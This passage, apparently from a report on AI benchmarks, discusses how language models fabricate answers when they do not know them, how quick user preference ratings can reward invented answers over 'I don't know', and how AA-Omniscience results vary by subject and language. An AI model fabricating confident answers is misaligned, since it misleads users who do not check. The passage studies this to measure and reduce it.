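Users see a refusal at once but notice a fabrication only if they check the answer. If developers ask them to compare replies straight away, users may easily prefer an invented book title to "I don't know". Training on such preferences would then work against the methods described above.

People who can check the facts may judge differently. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, experts compared pairs of otherwise comprehensive responses in preference studies by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and hallucinations were one of the main factors in their choices. Artificial Analysis and Harvey then changed their joint test of legal work so that a task with even one serious hallucination scores zero. But because the experts chose between two full responses, the studies do not show how often they would have preferred a refusal to a partly wrong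 answer.

### Other subjects and other languages

A model that has learned to decline in one subject may still guess in another. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. These differences reflect knowledge as well as caution, but they show that a single average can mislead someone interested in one subject. Finnish political history is a narrow subject, and a model's average for the humanities may be a poor guide to how the model performs on it.

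AA-Omniscience results may also not apply to other languages, because the test is only in English and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. Artificial Analysis has a separate ranking of models in 16 languages, but not in Finnish. That ranking uses multiple-choice questions with four options, so it does not measure whether a model declines when it should.

Caution learned in English may partly carry over to Finnish, because the familiarity signal that Brzezinka measured was nearly the same in Polish and English. A model that relies on that signal should decline a question about an unfamiliar Finnish name in either language. If it has instead learned to react to typical English wording, it may go back to guessing in Finnish.

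A researcher could test this by translating the public AA-Omniscience questions into Finnish and comparing how often a model declines them in each language. The comparison should include only questions that the model fails to answer correctly in both languages, since it may also know fewer facts in Finnish. To learn whether the model declines questions about Finnish government talks, the researcher would have to write new questions and check the answers against newspaper archives.
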